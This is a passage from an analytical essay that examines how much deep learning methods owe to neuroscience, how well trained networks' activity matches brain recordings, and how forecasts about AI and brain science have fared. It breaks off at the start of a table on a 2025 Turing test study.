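This doesn't rule out influence, since a finding can prompt the right idea in someone who already has most of the theory. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. Hassabis and colleagues call biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement". They care about what the brain computes and which algorithms it uses, and much less about how its cells carry them out. Gershman accepts that neuroscience can support existing algorithms through what he calls convergence, where engineers and evolution independently arrive at similar solutions. Neither side claims that AI has to wait until people understand the brain.

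### Questions to ask of each case

The word "inspired" can cover almost any connection, so it helps to ask more exact questions about each method. Did its inventors use a specific finding, or only a general idea, such as that the brain consists of many connected cells? Did the finding come before the method? Would somebody probably have invented the method without it? The last answer is always partly a guess, but it is more reliable if people in other fields developed the same method in a different way.

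Hassabis and colleagues define neuroscience to include psychology and every other field that studies the brain or the behaviour it produces, which makes their claim easier to defend. But the brain-understanding objection is about mechanisms inside the brain. A psychologist can find out how quickly a rat learns to press a lever without knowing anything about its neurons, so a method that came from psychology gives little support to the brain requirement. It might give more support to the theory requirement, the claim that every route to human-level AI depends on a scientific theory of cognition.

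### The artificial neuron

In 1943 the neurophysiologist McCulloch and the logician Pitts described a model in which a unit fires if enough of its inputs fire. They took from physiology that neurons send all-or-none pulses, that a neuron needs enough stimulation to fire, and that some connections inhibit. A unit with two inputs computes "and" if its threshold is two, because it fires only when both inputs do, and "or" if its threshold is one. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network of such units that learned by adjusting its weights after mistakes.

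So the inventors started from real findings about neurons, but deep learning later dropped the most specific one, that a neuron fires in all-or-none pulses. Suppose a unit fires when its total input reaches 1, and the total is now 0.7. A slightly larger weight raises the total to 0.75, but the output is still 0. The error stays the same, so backpropagation doesn't raise the weight further. To use backpropagation, researchers replaced the all-or-none pulse with an output that changes gradually as the input changes.

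That leaves a weighted sum followed by a simple rule. Statisticians had been fitting weighted sums to data since the early nineteenth century, long before the model neuron. In 1936 Ronald Fisher used one to sort irises into species by their petal and sepal measurements. Someone would surely have invented the single unit without any neuroscience.

It's harder to say this about joining many units into a network that learns as a whole. The brain was the obvious model for such a network, and for decades most of the people who pursued the idea were interested in brains. Neuroscience did contribute here, but the contribution was a general idea that neuroscientists already knew enough to supply in the 1940s.

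### The visual cortex and convolutional networks

The strongest case that neuroscience contributed to deep learning comes from computer vision. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel published recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. The cells they called simple cells responded to light at particular places on the retina, and each typically had a region where light excited it next to one where light inhibited it. They later described complex cells, which respond to a similar pattern anywhere within a somewhat larger area. The Japanese engineer Kunihiko Fukushima used these findings in his 1980 neural network, the neocognitron, which alternates layers of feature detectors with layers that respond when any of several neighbouring detectors does. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues trained a network of this general type with backpropagation to read handwritten digits from ZIP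 codes.

The finding was specific and came two decades before the method, and Fukushima credited it as his source. Yet Gershman went back to the recordings and found that they contradict weight sharing, the assumption that made the method practical. A convolutional network uses the same detector at every position, so all the units in one set share the same weights. The first layer of LeCun's network had 768 units with 25 inputs each, which would have meant learning 19,200 weights if each unit had its own. Because the units formed 12 sets with shared weights, the layer needed only 12 × 25 = 300.

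The simple cells Hubel and Wiesel studied differed from one another. Their receptive fields (the parts of the scene to which they respond) were 4 to 10 degrees across, compared with about one degree for the sharpest part of human vision. Some had long, narrow centres and wide flanks, others had large centres, and some had only two regions side by side. Of 45 cells, 36 responded through only one eye and nine through either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel showed that receptive fields get larger away from the centre of gaze, which a network that uses the same detector at every position can't reproduce.

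Gershman accepts that studies of the visual system inspired these networks, and an engineer who ignores the differences between cells has still learned something from them. But his comparison shows that the most useful step, weight sharing, came from the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, as Brooks noted. Engineers were already sliding small filters across images to find edges.

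Other borrowed details have lasted less well. Hassabis and colleagues list divisive normalization, in which the activity of neighbouring cells scales down each cell's response, among the features that networks took from the cortex. The ImageNet network of 2012 used a similar form of normalization. Two years later, a group at Oxford found that the 2012 version didn't improve their results and left it out of most of their networks.

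### Learning from predicted reward

In reinforcement learning a program has to work out which of its earlier situations led to a reward that came later. Temporal-difference (TD) learning does this by comparing successive predictions. In its simplest form the program keeps a value V for each situation, which is its estimate of the reward to come, and updates the estimate after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

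- s is the situation the program was in, and s′ is the one it has just reached.
- r is any reward it received on the way.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
- α sets how large each correction is.

The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the program's new estimate of future reward and its old one. Suppose a dog has learned that food follows a bell, so that the bell has a value of 1, and an experimenter now switches on a light just before the bell. The light's value starts at 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the error when the bell rings is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and the light's value rises to 0.45. The light gains this value even if the experimenter gives no food that day, whereas a program that learned only from actual rewards would leave it at 0. Animals learn this way too, and psychologists call it second-order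 conditioning.

Hassabis and colleagues cite second-order conditioning as particularly relevant to the invention of TD learning, which they call "inextricably intertwined" with research on animals. Sutton and his former supervisor Andrew Barto published models of conditioning while developing their algorithms. Gershman compared two of these publications, from 1981 and 1990, and found that they explain largely the same experiments, though only the later one uses TD learning. He argues that if the animal data had been enough to suggest the algorithm, Sutton and Barto would have had it in 1981. Between the two publications, they clarified the engineering problem.

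The nine years show that the data weren't sufficient, but they might still have been necessary. A better reason to doubt that they were is the draughts program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel described in 1959. It adjusted its evaluation of a position to agree better with its evaluation of later ones, which is close to TD learning. Samuel was working on a board game, so somebody would probably have developed TD learning without the experiments on dogs.

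These were experiments on behaviour, and the neuroscience came afterwards. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that the firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys behaves much like the prediction error. The neurons fire when juice arrives unexpectedly. Once the monkey has learned that a signal predicts the juice, they fire at the signal and no longer at the juice, and if the juice doesn't come, their firing drops. In the example of the dog, the error is 1 − 1 = 0 when the expected food arrives and 0 − 1 = −1 when it doesn't. The three scientists could recognize this pattern because the algorithm already existed.

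The discovery still mattered to AI, because it encouraged people to take reinforcement learning seriously. In 2009, Legg was confident in reinforcement learning partly because of what neuroscientists had found in the brain. This is the second kind of help that Hassabis and colleagues describe, and neuroscience can provide it only after engineers have developed the method.

### Replay and the protection of memories

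In 2015 DeepMind published a network that learned to play dozens of Atari games from screen pixels. It stored recent experiences, up to a million video frames, and trained on random samples from this store. Without the store, it would have learned from long runs of nearly identical frames, which makes training unstable.

Hassabis and colleagues, who worked at the same company, write that theories of the hippocampus directly inspired this method, experience replay. The hippocampus, a part of the brain, can record an event after a single exposure. During sleep and rest it replays patterns of activity from earlier experience, and many neuroscientists think this replay gradually transfers memories to the cortex. Hassabis and colleagues compare DeepMind's store of frames to "a very primitive hippocampus".

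The order of events does not fit this account well. Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced experience replay in 1992 so that learning programs could learn more from each experience. Neuroscientists had published a hint of replay in sleeping rats in 1989, but the clear evidence came in 1994 and the influential theory in 1995. Hassabis and colleagues also mention that the theory was meant to explain how brains avoid the loss of old skills that researchers had noticed in artificial networks. So the idea passed from AI to neuroscience and back, and engineers already had experience replay before the idea returned.

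Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind published in 2017, owes more to measurements of the brain. When a mouse learns a task, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months while it learns other things. When experimenters reversed the growth, the mouse lost the skill. Similarly, after a network trains on one task, EWC identifies the weights that mattered most and makes them harder to change during the next, as if each were attached to a spring. The synapse finding was specific and came before the method, but DeepMind justified EWC with an argument from probability theory, so someone could have arrived at it from statistics. EWC also hasn't solved the problem of networks forgetting old tasks as they learn new ones, and Sutton and Javed are still working on it.

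### Backpropagation

Every large language model is trained with backpropagation, which has hardly any connection with brain science. Control engineers used a similar calculation around 1960 to plan flight paths. The Finnish student Seppo Linnainmaa published the general method in 1970, in a thesis about rounding errors, and Paul Werbos proposed it for neural networks in 1974. Hassabis and colleagues say that a group of neuroscientists and cognitive scientists first appreciated what the algorithm meant for understanding intelligence, but they don't claim that neuroscience supplied it. David Rumelhart, who led the 1986 paper that popularized backpropagation, was a psychologist.

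Neuroscientists long thought that brains couldn't learn by backpropagation. If a unit affects the output through a weight of 0.5, backpropagation computes that unit's share of the error by sending the output error backward, multiplied by the same 0.5. Signals cross most synapses in only one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections running backward, with strengths that stayed matched to the first set as the brain learned. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues weakened this objection by showing that a network can learn some tasks even when the backward weights are random and fixed, but the method did poorly in later tests on ImageNet.

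Geoffrey Hinton, another author of the 1986 paper, spent much of his career looking for the brain's version of backpropagation. In an interview on AIhub, he argued that evolution could surely have turned cells into something that performs backpropagation, since it can turn a stem cell into an eyeball or a tooth, but he was starting to think it probably hadn't. According to The Indian Panorama's *AI scientists are producing new theories of how the brain learns*, the success of AI models has led some scientists to ask again whether the brain does something similar.

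If the pioneers of deep learning had required biological realism, they would have given up their most important tool. Bostrom guessed in 1998 that a more realistic learning rule might do better, which was reasonable at the time, but the approach that worked was less realistic.

Rumelhart's group also proposed that a network could represent a concept by a pattern of activity spread over many units, with similar concepts having similar patterns. Language models depend on this idea when they turn each token into a long list of numbers. Hassabis and colleagues rightly count the idea among the group's lasting contributions. It was a psychological hypothesis about how people store knowledge, and observations of the brain gave it only general support.

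### Attention and the transformer

A transformer uses an operation called attention to calculate how much each token draws on the others. Suppose the network is processing the word "it" and, after comparing it with two earlier words, gives "cat" a score of 2 and "sat" a score of 0. It converts these scores into shares the same way a language model converts scores into probabilities, which gives "cat" 88% and "sat" 12%. It then multiplies the list of numbers representing each word by that word's share, adds the two lists together, and passes on the result. Training determines how the network calculates the scores.

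Hassabis and colleagues connect attention in AI to the primate visual system, which examines a scene one region at a time instead of processing all of it equally. Some networks copy this by processing an image in a series of "glimpses" and selecting the next location after each one. In 2014, such a network did well at finding objects in cluttered scenes. Hassabis and colleagues also mention networks that direct attention to their stored information, including a 2014 translation system.

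The transformer descends from the translation system. Dzmitry Bahdanau, lead author of the translation paper, later recalled thinking of how he did translation exercises at school, looking back and forth between the original sentence and his translation. Anyone who has translated a sentence could have noticed this without measuring the brain. Bahdanau's co-author Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing. In 2017 "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, which kept attention and removed the part of earlier networks that processed words one after another, mainly so that it could train faster on parallel chips.

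Attention in a transformer is also less closely related to the brain than its name suggests, and is nearly the opposite of attention in an animal. An animal attends to one thing because it can't process everything, whereas a basic transformer compares every token with every other. This takes up to a million comparisons for a 1,000-token passage and four times as many for a passage twice as long.

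### Brains as encouragement

Brain research can also affect AI by persuading people that an approach is worth years of work, even if it supplies no part of the method. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who helped start Google's deep learning project in 2011, told students in his online course that the brain might rely on a single learning algorithm. He cited the kind of rewiring experiment that had impressed Bostrom. If one piece of cortex can learn to hear or see, engineers might not need a separate program for each sense.

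The experiments affected people's willingness to try the approach. Before 2012, results alone seldom justified working on neural networks, so people needed some other reason to keep going. The experiments did not identify the algorithm, and they could not have shown that the approach would fail, because a single algorithm might work in machines even if the cortex used a hundred.

"I want to understand how the brain computes," Geoffrey Hinton told U of T News (*U of T's Geoffrey Hinton*). In an interview with Sana Labs (*Geoffrey Hinton*), he recalled his disappointment as a Cambridge student when a physiology course that was supposed to explain how the brain works explained only how neurons conduct their pulses. Giacaglia's *Making Things Think* quotes him as having "always been convinced" that only computation similar to the brain's would get AI to work.

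The brain's largest contribution to deep learning may have been as an existence proof that encouraged researchers to keep working on neural networks. If Hinton and a few others had been interested only in what worked best in 1995, they would probably have chosen another method, and the ImageNet result might have come years later. But people can draw encouragement from an existence proof without knowing how the brain works.

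Encouragement can also send people in less productive directions. Gershman names DeepMind, Vicarious and Numenta as companies whose founders hoped to build AI by studying the brain. DeepMind became a leading AI laboratory, but neither Vicarious nor Numenta has produced a leading model.

### Hinton's change of mind

Hinton was still looking for brain-like methods in December 2022, when he presented the "forward-forward" algorithm, which trains a network without sending errors backward. TechTalks' *What is the “forward-forward” algorithm, Geoffrey Hinton’s new AI technique?* (2022) describes it as part of his search for a more efficient, brain-inspired replacement for backpropagation.

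According to TIME (2023), Geoffrey Hinton had always believed that brains were better than the machines he was building and that the machines would improve as they became more like brains. In February 2023 he had what he called a "slow eureka moment" and concluded that digital intelligence might already be better than the brain, only on a smaller scale. He left Google that spring and began to warn publicly about the dangers of AI.

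Hinton's main reason, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), was that digital networks can share what they learn. Suppose two copies of a network read different documents. The first calculates that a weight should rise by 0.04 and the second by 0.02, and both then raise it by the average, 0.03. Each copy has now learned from both documents. People can't do this because no two brains have matching connections, so they have to explain things in words. Hinton imagined thousands of copies sharing in this way, and thought this was why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. He added that backpropagation scales better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

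In a lecture at University College Dublin in the spring of 2024, he said he had "stopped believing that if you make them more like brains, they'll get better", according to Analytics India Magazine's *AI Likely to Outsmart Us Before We Decode the Brain*. He thought it quite possible that machines would become smarter than people before people understood the brain. On StarTalk, according to a transcript in The Singju Post, he said that he had failed to find out how a brain gets the information it needs to change its connections, but that "we know how to do it in digital computers now".

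Hinton hasn't gone back on this. *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a Big Technology podcast interview from June 2026, is mostly about his much more contentious belief that AI is already conscious. *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture* (CEOInterviews) quotes him from the podcast giving the same reason he gave in 2023, that copies of a digital network can pool what they learn.

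Hinton's view deserves attention because he had believed the opposite for some fifty years and had good reasons to go on believing it. But his argument doesn't fully support his conclusion, because sharing weights explains how machines can take in so much data, not how well they use each piece of it. People learn many things from far fewer examples than a network needs, so some feature of the brain might still be worth imitating even if one brain can't be copied onto another.

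### What citation counts can measure

Experts draw very different lessons from the same history, and citation counts might help settle the disagreement. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2023) examined about 856,000 articles published in 421 neuroscience journals between 1970 and 2019. It found AI-related words in the titles or abstracts of 26,374 articles, or 3%. The share grew quickly from 2007 and reached about 10% by the end of the period. Since the 1990s, the articles that use AI have drawn mainly on mathematics, computing and other technical subjects rather than medicine and biology. Their authors have also become increasingly isolated from other neuroscientists.

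In *A Dynamical Cartography of the Epistemic Diffusion of Artificial Intelligence in Neuroscience*, Fontaine (2025) used a language model to map the same literature by topic. He found that AI and neuroscience are still growing together, especially in research on neurodegenerative diseases such as Alzheimer's. But methods developed in one part of neuroscience tend to stay there.

Both studies track the spread of AI into neuroscience. Testing the claim that neuroscience drives AI would require counting how often important AI papers rely on neuroscience. The data would also have to include conference papers, which both studies leave out even though AI researchers publish much of their work there. Even then the result would be hard to interpret, because some authors fail to cite what influenced them and others add a respectful reference to the brain after the fact. The Transmitter's *What are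 the most-cited neuroscience papers from the past 30 years?* (2025) reports that the surge of AI research within neuroscience is visible in the field's most-cited papers. This fits Gershman's view of the direction in which ideas travel, but it doesn't measure neuroscience's influence on AI.

Supporters of NeuroAI now describe the relationship between neuroscience and AI more modestly than in 2022. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026) says that the two fields have made significant progress recently but remain "only loosely inter-connected". It calls for closer ties, which it expects to make AI more efficient and wider in scope. Terrence Sejnowski signed both this paper and the earlier one that called neuroscience an essential driver. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) describes two communities with "fundamentally divergent perspectives",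 one that builds systems to behave intelligently and one that uses such systems as models of the brain.

### What the cases mean for the brain requirement

The methods differ in how much they took from the brain, and also in how much today's language models depend on them:

| Method | What its inventors took from brains or behaviour | Role in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial neuron | A general picture of neurons from the 1940s | Essential |
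| Patterns spread over many units | A psychological hypothesis | Essential |
| Backpropagation | No finding about the brain | Essential |
| Attention in the transformer | An everyday observation about translating | Essential |
| Convolutional networks | Recordings from the visual cortex | Small, mostly for images and sound |
| TD learning | Experiments on animal behaviour | Part of some training methods |
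| Experience replay | A theory of the hippocampus, after engineers had the method | Small |
| EWC | Measurements of synapses in mice | Small |

Nearly all the detailed findings that deep learning took from neuroscience were used in methods that language models could do without. Of these methods, convolutional networks mattered most to the wider history of deep learning, because their win in the ImageNet contest drew the field's attention to it. The neural recordings that inspired them were about fifty years old by then.

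A defender of neuroscience could object that it is unfair to ask what would have happened anyway, since somebody else would eventually have made almost any discovery, and by that standard no field has ever contributed anything. This is a good objection to Gershman's more dismissive remarks. Neuroscience may well have brought deep learning forward by many years, and a history that left out Hubel and Wiesel would be a bad one. But the brain requirement is the claim that AI can't proceed without an understanding of the brain, so whether another route existed matters a great deal to it.

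The defender could also make the weaker claim that human-level AI requires some knowledge of the brain. The history is compatible with this, since perhaps nobody would have built large networks of simple units without the example of the neuron. But people had that knowledge long before Allen and Greaves wrote in 2011, so needing it was no reason to expect a delay. They thought an understanding of every facet of the brain was missing, and the engineers who built language models over the next decade made almost no use of anything neuroscientists discovered in that time.

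## Whether capable networks resemble brains

Language models may resemble brains even though they were built without much help from neuroscience. Some researchers argue that deep learning works because training arrived at the same principles the brain uses, and that the brain therefore mattered after all.

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) make an especially strong version of this argument in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They compare brains and networks to the eyes of vertebrates and cephalopods (such as squid and octopuses), which evolved separately but both work like a camera. Brains and networks may likewise arrive at the same solution to the same problem. Shen, Zhao and colleagues suggest that becoming brain-like may even be "a necessary stepping stone" to higher capabilities.

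This argument conflates the claim that capable networks resemble brains, which researchers can test, with the claim that somebody had to understand brains to build such networks. Networks could resemble brains even if nobody needed to understand brains to build them, just as squid eyes resemble ours although the two evolved independently.

### Measuring the resemblance

Nobody knows which unit in a network should correspond to which neuron in a brain. Researchers avoid the problem by asking whether some mixture of units can predict what a neuron does. Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, describe the usual procedure:

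1. Present the same sentences or pictures to the network and to people or animals, and record the activity of both.
2. Take part of this material and use linear regression to find the weighted sum of the network's units that comes closest to each neuron's responses.
3. Apply the same weights to the rest of the material, which the regression hasn't seen, and calculate how well the predictions correlate with the actual responses.
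4. Divide this correlation by the noise ceiling, an estimate of the best correlation that any model could achieve.
5. Do this for each layer of the network and report the best one.

Suppose the regression finds that a neuron's firing rate is about three times unit A's activity, minus unit B's activity. If a new picture produces an activity of 4 in A and 2 in B, the predicted rate is 12 − 2 = 10 spikes a second. Testing on new material matters because a regression with enough units can fit almost any set of responses, including random ones.

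The noise ceiling is necessary because a neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same picture. To estimate it, *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) split the repeated presentations of each picture into two halves and measured how well the responses in the two halves matched. If a network's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.24 and the ceiling is 0.32, its score is 0.24 divided by 0.32, or 0.75. Researchers still use this method, and *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) follows nearly the same steps.

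### The first results

In *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014) studied inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognize objects. They recorded from 168 IT sites while showing 5,760 pictures of animals, boats, chairs and other objects, in varied positions and on unrelated backgrounds.

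They then generated thousands of small convolutional networks that differed in 57 settings, such as the number of layers. Among 2,016 networks with random settings, the ones that sorted objects more accurately also tended to predict the neurons better, with a correlation of 0.55. Among 2,043 networks whose settings were chosen only to improve accuracy, the correlation was 0.78. The best of these predicted the neurons as well as networks whose settings were chosen to predict neurons.

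Yamins and colleagues built a network that matched people's accuracy on an object-recognition task. It predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, meaning the variation in neurons' responses that isn't noise. This was nearly twice as much as the best earlier models predicted, although the researchers had not fitted the network's design to neural data. A hypothetical observer that knew every object's category predicted the responses less well, so category knowledge alone could not account for the network's result.

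This result is impressive, but it doesn't clearly show that the networks rediscovered the brain's methods. Yamins and colleagues claimed it only for "a biologically appropriate model class". All their candidate models were convolutional networks, a design that Fukushima had based partly on recordings from the visual cortex. Some of the resemblance may therefore come from that design.

The transformer architecture wasn't modeled on the brain, so a match between the two would be better evidence of convergence. Schrimpf and colleagues tested 43 language models on three sets of recordings from people who were reading or listening, two made with brain scanners and one with electrodes on the brain. The best model overall, a version of GPT-2, reached nearly 100% of the noise ceiling on two sets and 32% on the third, which used stories about five minutes long. Models that were better at predicting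 the next word tended to match the brain better, with an average correlation of 0.44, but skill at other language tasks showed no such relationship. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system also works by prediction.

The 100% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it is relative to noise ceilings, which were correlations of only 0.32, 0.17 and 0.20. Even the highest of these accounts for only about 10% of the variation in the recordings (0.32² ≈ 0.10), so a perfect score leaves most of the variation unexplained, whether it is noise or something the method can't detect. Untrained models also scored well above chance. Schrimpf and colleagues took this as a sign that the architecture matters, but it could also mean that a regression can partly predict the recordings from almost any large, varied set of numbers that depends on the sentence.

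Their conclusion about prediction is also open to doubt. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* suggests another explanation, that language models fit brain data because training discovers useful features of language. The brain could use the same features without learning them by guessing the next word.

### Better networks that match the brain less well

If networks improve by becoming more brain-like, the best ones should match the brain best. For some years this was true of vision networks. Then, in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023), Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that more accurate networks were predicting neural activity in this brain area less well.

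They found this trend in three sets of recordings on Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by how well they match brains. They then tested 135 networks on recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys had looked at different parts of the same photographs so that the experimenters could map which parts made the neurons fire. A network with 84.9% accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons' responses no better than one with 74.3%. The maps may explain this, because the monkeys' neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces, while the best-fitting units in the most accurate networks responded strongly to the background.

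This experiment is not very convincing on its own, because each monkey saw only 14 photographs and the recordings covered 95 neurons. But the larger Brain-Score data showed the same thing. In a 2025 paper, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where networks explained about half of the neural variance. They also tested a large library of networks, 111 of which recognized objects about as accurately as people and four of which did better. One of these four, released in 2023, matched IT no better than a network from 2019.

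The decline isn't inevitable. In an online game, people marked the parts of a picture that helped them recognize an object. When researchers trained networks with an extra penalty for relying on different parts, the networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better. The same architectures could therefore learn a more human solution than the one ordinary training had produced.

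Ready-made networks differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to say what caused the decline. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, avoided this by training more than 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the amount of data. They measured the match to neurons in four visual areas and also the match to behaviour, that is, whether a network confuses the same objects as primates do. They fitted these curves:

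Neural match = 0.48 − 0.55 × C⁻⁰·¹⁶

Behavioural match = 1 − 1.4 × C⁻⁰·⁰⁶

C is the computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. At 10¹⁹ operations, C is a million, and the formulas give 0.42 for neurons and 0.39 for behaviour. With a thousand times as much computation, they give 0.46 and 0.60. More training computation makes a network's mistakes much more like a primate's but hardly changes how well its units predict neurons, a score that cannot exceed 0.48 on this curve. The behavioural curve approaches a perfect score, but only when extrapolated far beyond the networks in the experiment.

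Gokce and Schrimpf found that the neural match levels off, and Linsley and colleagues found that it falls. Neither result fits the idea that networks keep improving by becoming more like the visual cortex. Gokce and Schrimpf's controlled experiment also supports the suspicion that networks inherit some of their resemblance to the cortex from their architecture. Fully convolutional networks matched the cortex fairly well even before training, while vision transformers started lower and caught up only after training on a lot of data.

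### Language models and scale

The results for language are less consistent. Shen and colleagues compared 36 language models and 594 vision models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that performed better tended to match the brain more closely, with correlations of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. These correlations are high for so many different models, and they are the best evidence for the rediscovery argument.

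Shen and colleagues used a different measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which doesn't involve fitting a regression. It tests, roughly, whether items that are similar for the network are also similar for the brain. The people in the scanner were looking at pictures, while the language models received captions for them. The high correlation is therefore some evidence of how both represent the content of a scene, but little evidence of how people process sentences.

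Studies of people listening or reading have found less benefit from scale. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) found that models with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, although models with 1 billion did clearly worse. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) used scans of 112 people who listened to *The Little Prince* in English, Chinese or French. Across six models, it found no systematic improvement from about 7 billion to about 14 billion parameters.

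Earlier studies had often found that larger models predict brain activity better, but larger models also provide more numbers to fit with in the regression that makes the predictions. The review *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study that corrected for this by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and dimensions. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed.

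All of these models are small by the standards of 2026, and outside researchers generally can't record the activity inside the leading commercial models. Still, language models have become far more capable as companies have scaled them well beyond 3 billion parameters. If their match to the brain stops rising near that size, a closer resemblance to the brain can't explain most of the later gains.

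### Grid cells and the limits of prediction

A high score means that a weighted sum of a network's units can predict the activity of neurons. It doesn't show that the network and the brain use the same mechanism, and research on navigation illustrates how much their mechanisms can differ.

As a rat explores a room, each of its grid cells fires at evenly spaced points that form a triangular lattice across the floor. Several research groups, including one at DeepMind, reported grid-like units in networks trained to track position from speed and direction of movement. This looked like a rediscovery of the brain's pattern, because the task itself doesn't include a grid.

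In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 such networks with different architectures, learning rules and ways of reporting position. Most learned the task, with an error below 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres square. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though a network needed only one grid-like unit to count.

Whether grids appeared depended decisively on the output format the programmers chose. No grids appeared when networks were trained to output their position as coordinates, or when each output unit had to respond most at one location and gradually less around it. Grids appeared reliably only when each unit also had to be suppressed in a ring around its preferred location, and the ring's width and the strength of the suppression were carefully chosen. The output units were meant to represent place cells,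 neurons that fire at particular locations, but real place cells fire over areas of different sizes and many prefer several locations. When Schaeffer and colleagues added this variety, the networks still navigated well but the grids disappeared.

The grids also lacked an important property of real ones. An animal's grid cells form groups with different spacings, each about 1.4 times the last, whereas most of the networks learned only one spacing, which depended on a width the programmer had chosen. The search had concentrated on settings known to produce grids, so grids probably appear less often than its results suggest. A follow-up paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues, 2023), concluded that biological grid cells probably have a different origin from the ones in trained networks.

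Yet networks of this type had predicted activity in the relevant part of a mouse's brain almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that much of this accuracy came from the regression. Networks whose activity varied in more independent ways scored higher, perhaps because they gave the regression more signals to combine. They called this evidence preliminary. Defenders of prediction can fairly reply, as *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* points out, that models containing only grid cells predict activity in this region less well. The region evidently does more than make grids, so a network without them could still capture part of what happens there, though the score doesn't show which part.

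*Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) tests the measure more directly. It altered the weights of the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard while keeping the network's overall function the same. Depending on the weights, the network's IT score ranged from 0.618 to 0.719. Much of this range came from tuning to particular neurons and pictures, but a difference of 0.039 remained on neurons and pictures not used in the tuning. Networks that perform the same function can therefore differ in how closely they appear to resemble a brain.

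*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested language models against much tougher controls than usual, such as random features of the same size and the model's own features shifted in time. Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat a basic baseline, but none passed once the model also had to beat the best of these controls. The paper is a single-author preprint, and in one dataset even recordings from other people's brains failed a similar test, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that the matches are spurious.

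*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained language models to lose their resemblance to brain recordings while trying to preserve their general ability with language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than comparison models that kept the resemblance. Apparently some of the features that predict brain activity also help a model handle language, as one would expect if brains and models both had to learn the same facts about words and sentences. They could still process those facts in very different ways.

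### What convergence would support

If better measures did reveal deep similarities, networks would be useful evidence about brains. Yamins and colleagues, for example, took their result to suggest that the need to recognize objects had shaped the visual cortex, and neuroscientists can test such ideas much more easily on a network than on a monkey. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that even this inference is risky, because different objectives can produce the same responses and networks with the same objective can reach different solutions. Researchers therefore still have to check in the brain any hypothesis that a matching network suggests. They also have to explain the network, since modelling the visual system with a deep network can just replace one black box with another, as Linsley and colleagues noted in 2023.

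Whether or not capable networks resemble brains, their success counts against the claim that engineers must understand the brain before they can build AI, at least for the abilities that networks already have. If training finds the brain's solutions by itself, engineers can have those solutions without first learning them from neuroscientists. If capable networks turn out to be quite unlike brains, then the brain's solutions aren't the only ones that work.

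Shen and colleagues suggest that resemblance to the brain is a necessary step towards capability. They observed that a network's match to the brain rises before its performance does during training, but that order doesn't show that the match is necessary. Even if every capable network had to become brain-like first, that wouldn't require its builders to understand the brain. The networks in the study became brain-like without anyone aiming for it.

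Brain recordings might still help engineers. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* also reports that models trained to match the brain more closely did somewhat better on linguistic tasks. But the recordings there were training data, and an engineer can train a model on recordings without knowing what the recorded neurons are doing.

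## How both sides' predictions have fared

In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that scientists would understand every region of the brain in detail within two decades, so that forecast came due in 2025. Most of the other forecasts are still open. He predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029, and Allen and Greaves's claim that there would be no human-level AI by 2045 has almost twenty years left. We can only judge the open forecasts by intermediate results, which look very different in AI and in brain science.

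### The Turing test in 2025

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games played by 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. In each game a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time, and after five minutes said which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell them apart would pick the machine about half the time.

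One of the machines was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules. Jones and Bergen included it to check that the judges could spot a weak opponent. The other three were language models told to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, two of them were also told to play an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

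| Machine | Undergraduates who took it for the person | Prolific workers who did | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
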